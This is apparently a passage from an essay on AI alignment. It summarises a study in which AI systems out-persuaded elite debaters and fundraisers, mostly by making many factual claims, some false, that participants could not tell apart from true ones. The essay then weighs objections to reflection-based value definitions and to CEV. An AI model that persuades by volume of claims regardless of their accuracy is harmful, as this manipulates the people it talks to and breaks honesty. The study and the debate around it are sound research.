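### How well AI already persuades

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, to measure how persuasive current AI systems are. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

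The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them in advance. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to be statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

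The AI's lead over debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly a debater's message length and writing speed. Debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

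In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

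These results count against relying on people to notice when something is distorting their reflection. They don't refute Christiano's claim about equally sophisticated defenders, because no participant had an assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues could test that claim by giving some participants an AI that checks what they are told or gets them to slow down. The fading is reassuring for people who reflect over decades, as long as they don't hear the same message every week, which the experiments didn't examine. It is less reassuring for a scheme that relies on what a person will think tomorrow, since the effect may not wear off within a day. The participants were also volunteers talking to strangers about policy, and a person's basic values may be harder to change.

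### Who decides which reflection counts

Stuart Armstrong, who had argued with Mindermann that observation can't separate preferences from mistakes, objected to defining human values by any process of reflection because he could already foresee ways for one to fail. Social pressure might take over, ideal surroundings might change people for the worse, or people might choose a "siren world", a future that looks attractive but is bad to live in. If people today can describe these outcomes as failures, they can't be defining their values as whatever the process produces.

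Another participant replied that the people doing the reflecting could describe the failures too, by sealing off part of the process and examining it from outside. Armstrong didn't trust them to think of every problem he had thought of, or to do so before they had altered themselves. Including more kinds of people would help but would add to the social pressures. He concluded that people should work on the questions about values now and leave the technical ones to their successors.

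His objection is harder to answer when real people do the reflecting over time. People today can at least examine a hypothetical process from outside. But if a whole society's values slowly drift, eventually nobody is left who would call the result a failure.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a fact about where reflection leads. He imagines an AI that truthfully answers questions such as what someone would think if ten copies of her debated for a given time. Once she has all the answers, he thinks, there is almost nothing more to learn about her values on reflection. But the answers may conflict. The officer might learn that she would favour a ban after a month with the medical evidence, but legal sale after ten years of living among people who use the drug. Further answers can't settle which of these selves she should obey, so she has to choose as the person she is now.

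Dai noticed that Carlsmith had offered this as a reason to think that alignment needs no great philosophical achievement, even though it amounts to a theory of what values are. Dai is very uncertain about such theories and doesn't want humanity to bet the universe on one. Delegating judgment still involves such a choice, because handing it to oneself after 24 hours of ordinary life favours one kind of reflection over another, such as a month in a library.

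*Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) proposes a criterion for this choice, as an alternative to CEV or a variation on it. Under this proposal, an AI should aim at legitimate reasoning, a concept meant to generalize logical validity and coherent probabilities, so that people could trust its conclusions for good reasons and not because it is a superhuman persuader. A commenter on the paper thought that legitimacy belongs inside CEV, as part of what it means to extrapolate someone properly. This seems right, and it means that CEV's builders would also need a definition of legitimacy, which is still missing.

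### The objections that CEV shares

Carlsmith's objection applies to CEV in full, because somebody still has to decide which version of people's wishes the extrapolation starts from. Armstrong's applies too, and CEV is arguably less able to handle it, because the machine reflects out of sight and people may discover a fault only after it has acted. Dai's doubts about unfamiliar situations are no easier for CEV to answer, since knowing everything a superintelligence knows would be a very unfamiliar situation. If the extrapolation contains models detailed enough to be people, they may want their own world to continue, as Christiano's delegates might.

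CEV is less vulnerable to persuasion than reflection by real people. Marketers can't reach the extrapolated people, although those people might manipulate one another, and the extrapolation would start from minds that real persuaders had already influenced. CEV also doesn't leave people to compete for resources for decades while they decide what they want.

But CEV has this advantage only once somebody switches it on, and even Yudkowsky would not start with it. Until then, its supporters need people to stay in control, keep their options open and avoid being manipulated, so they too need something like Christiano's assistant.
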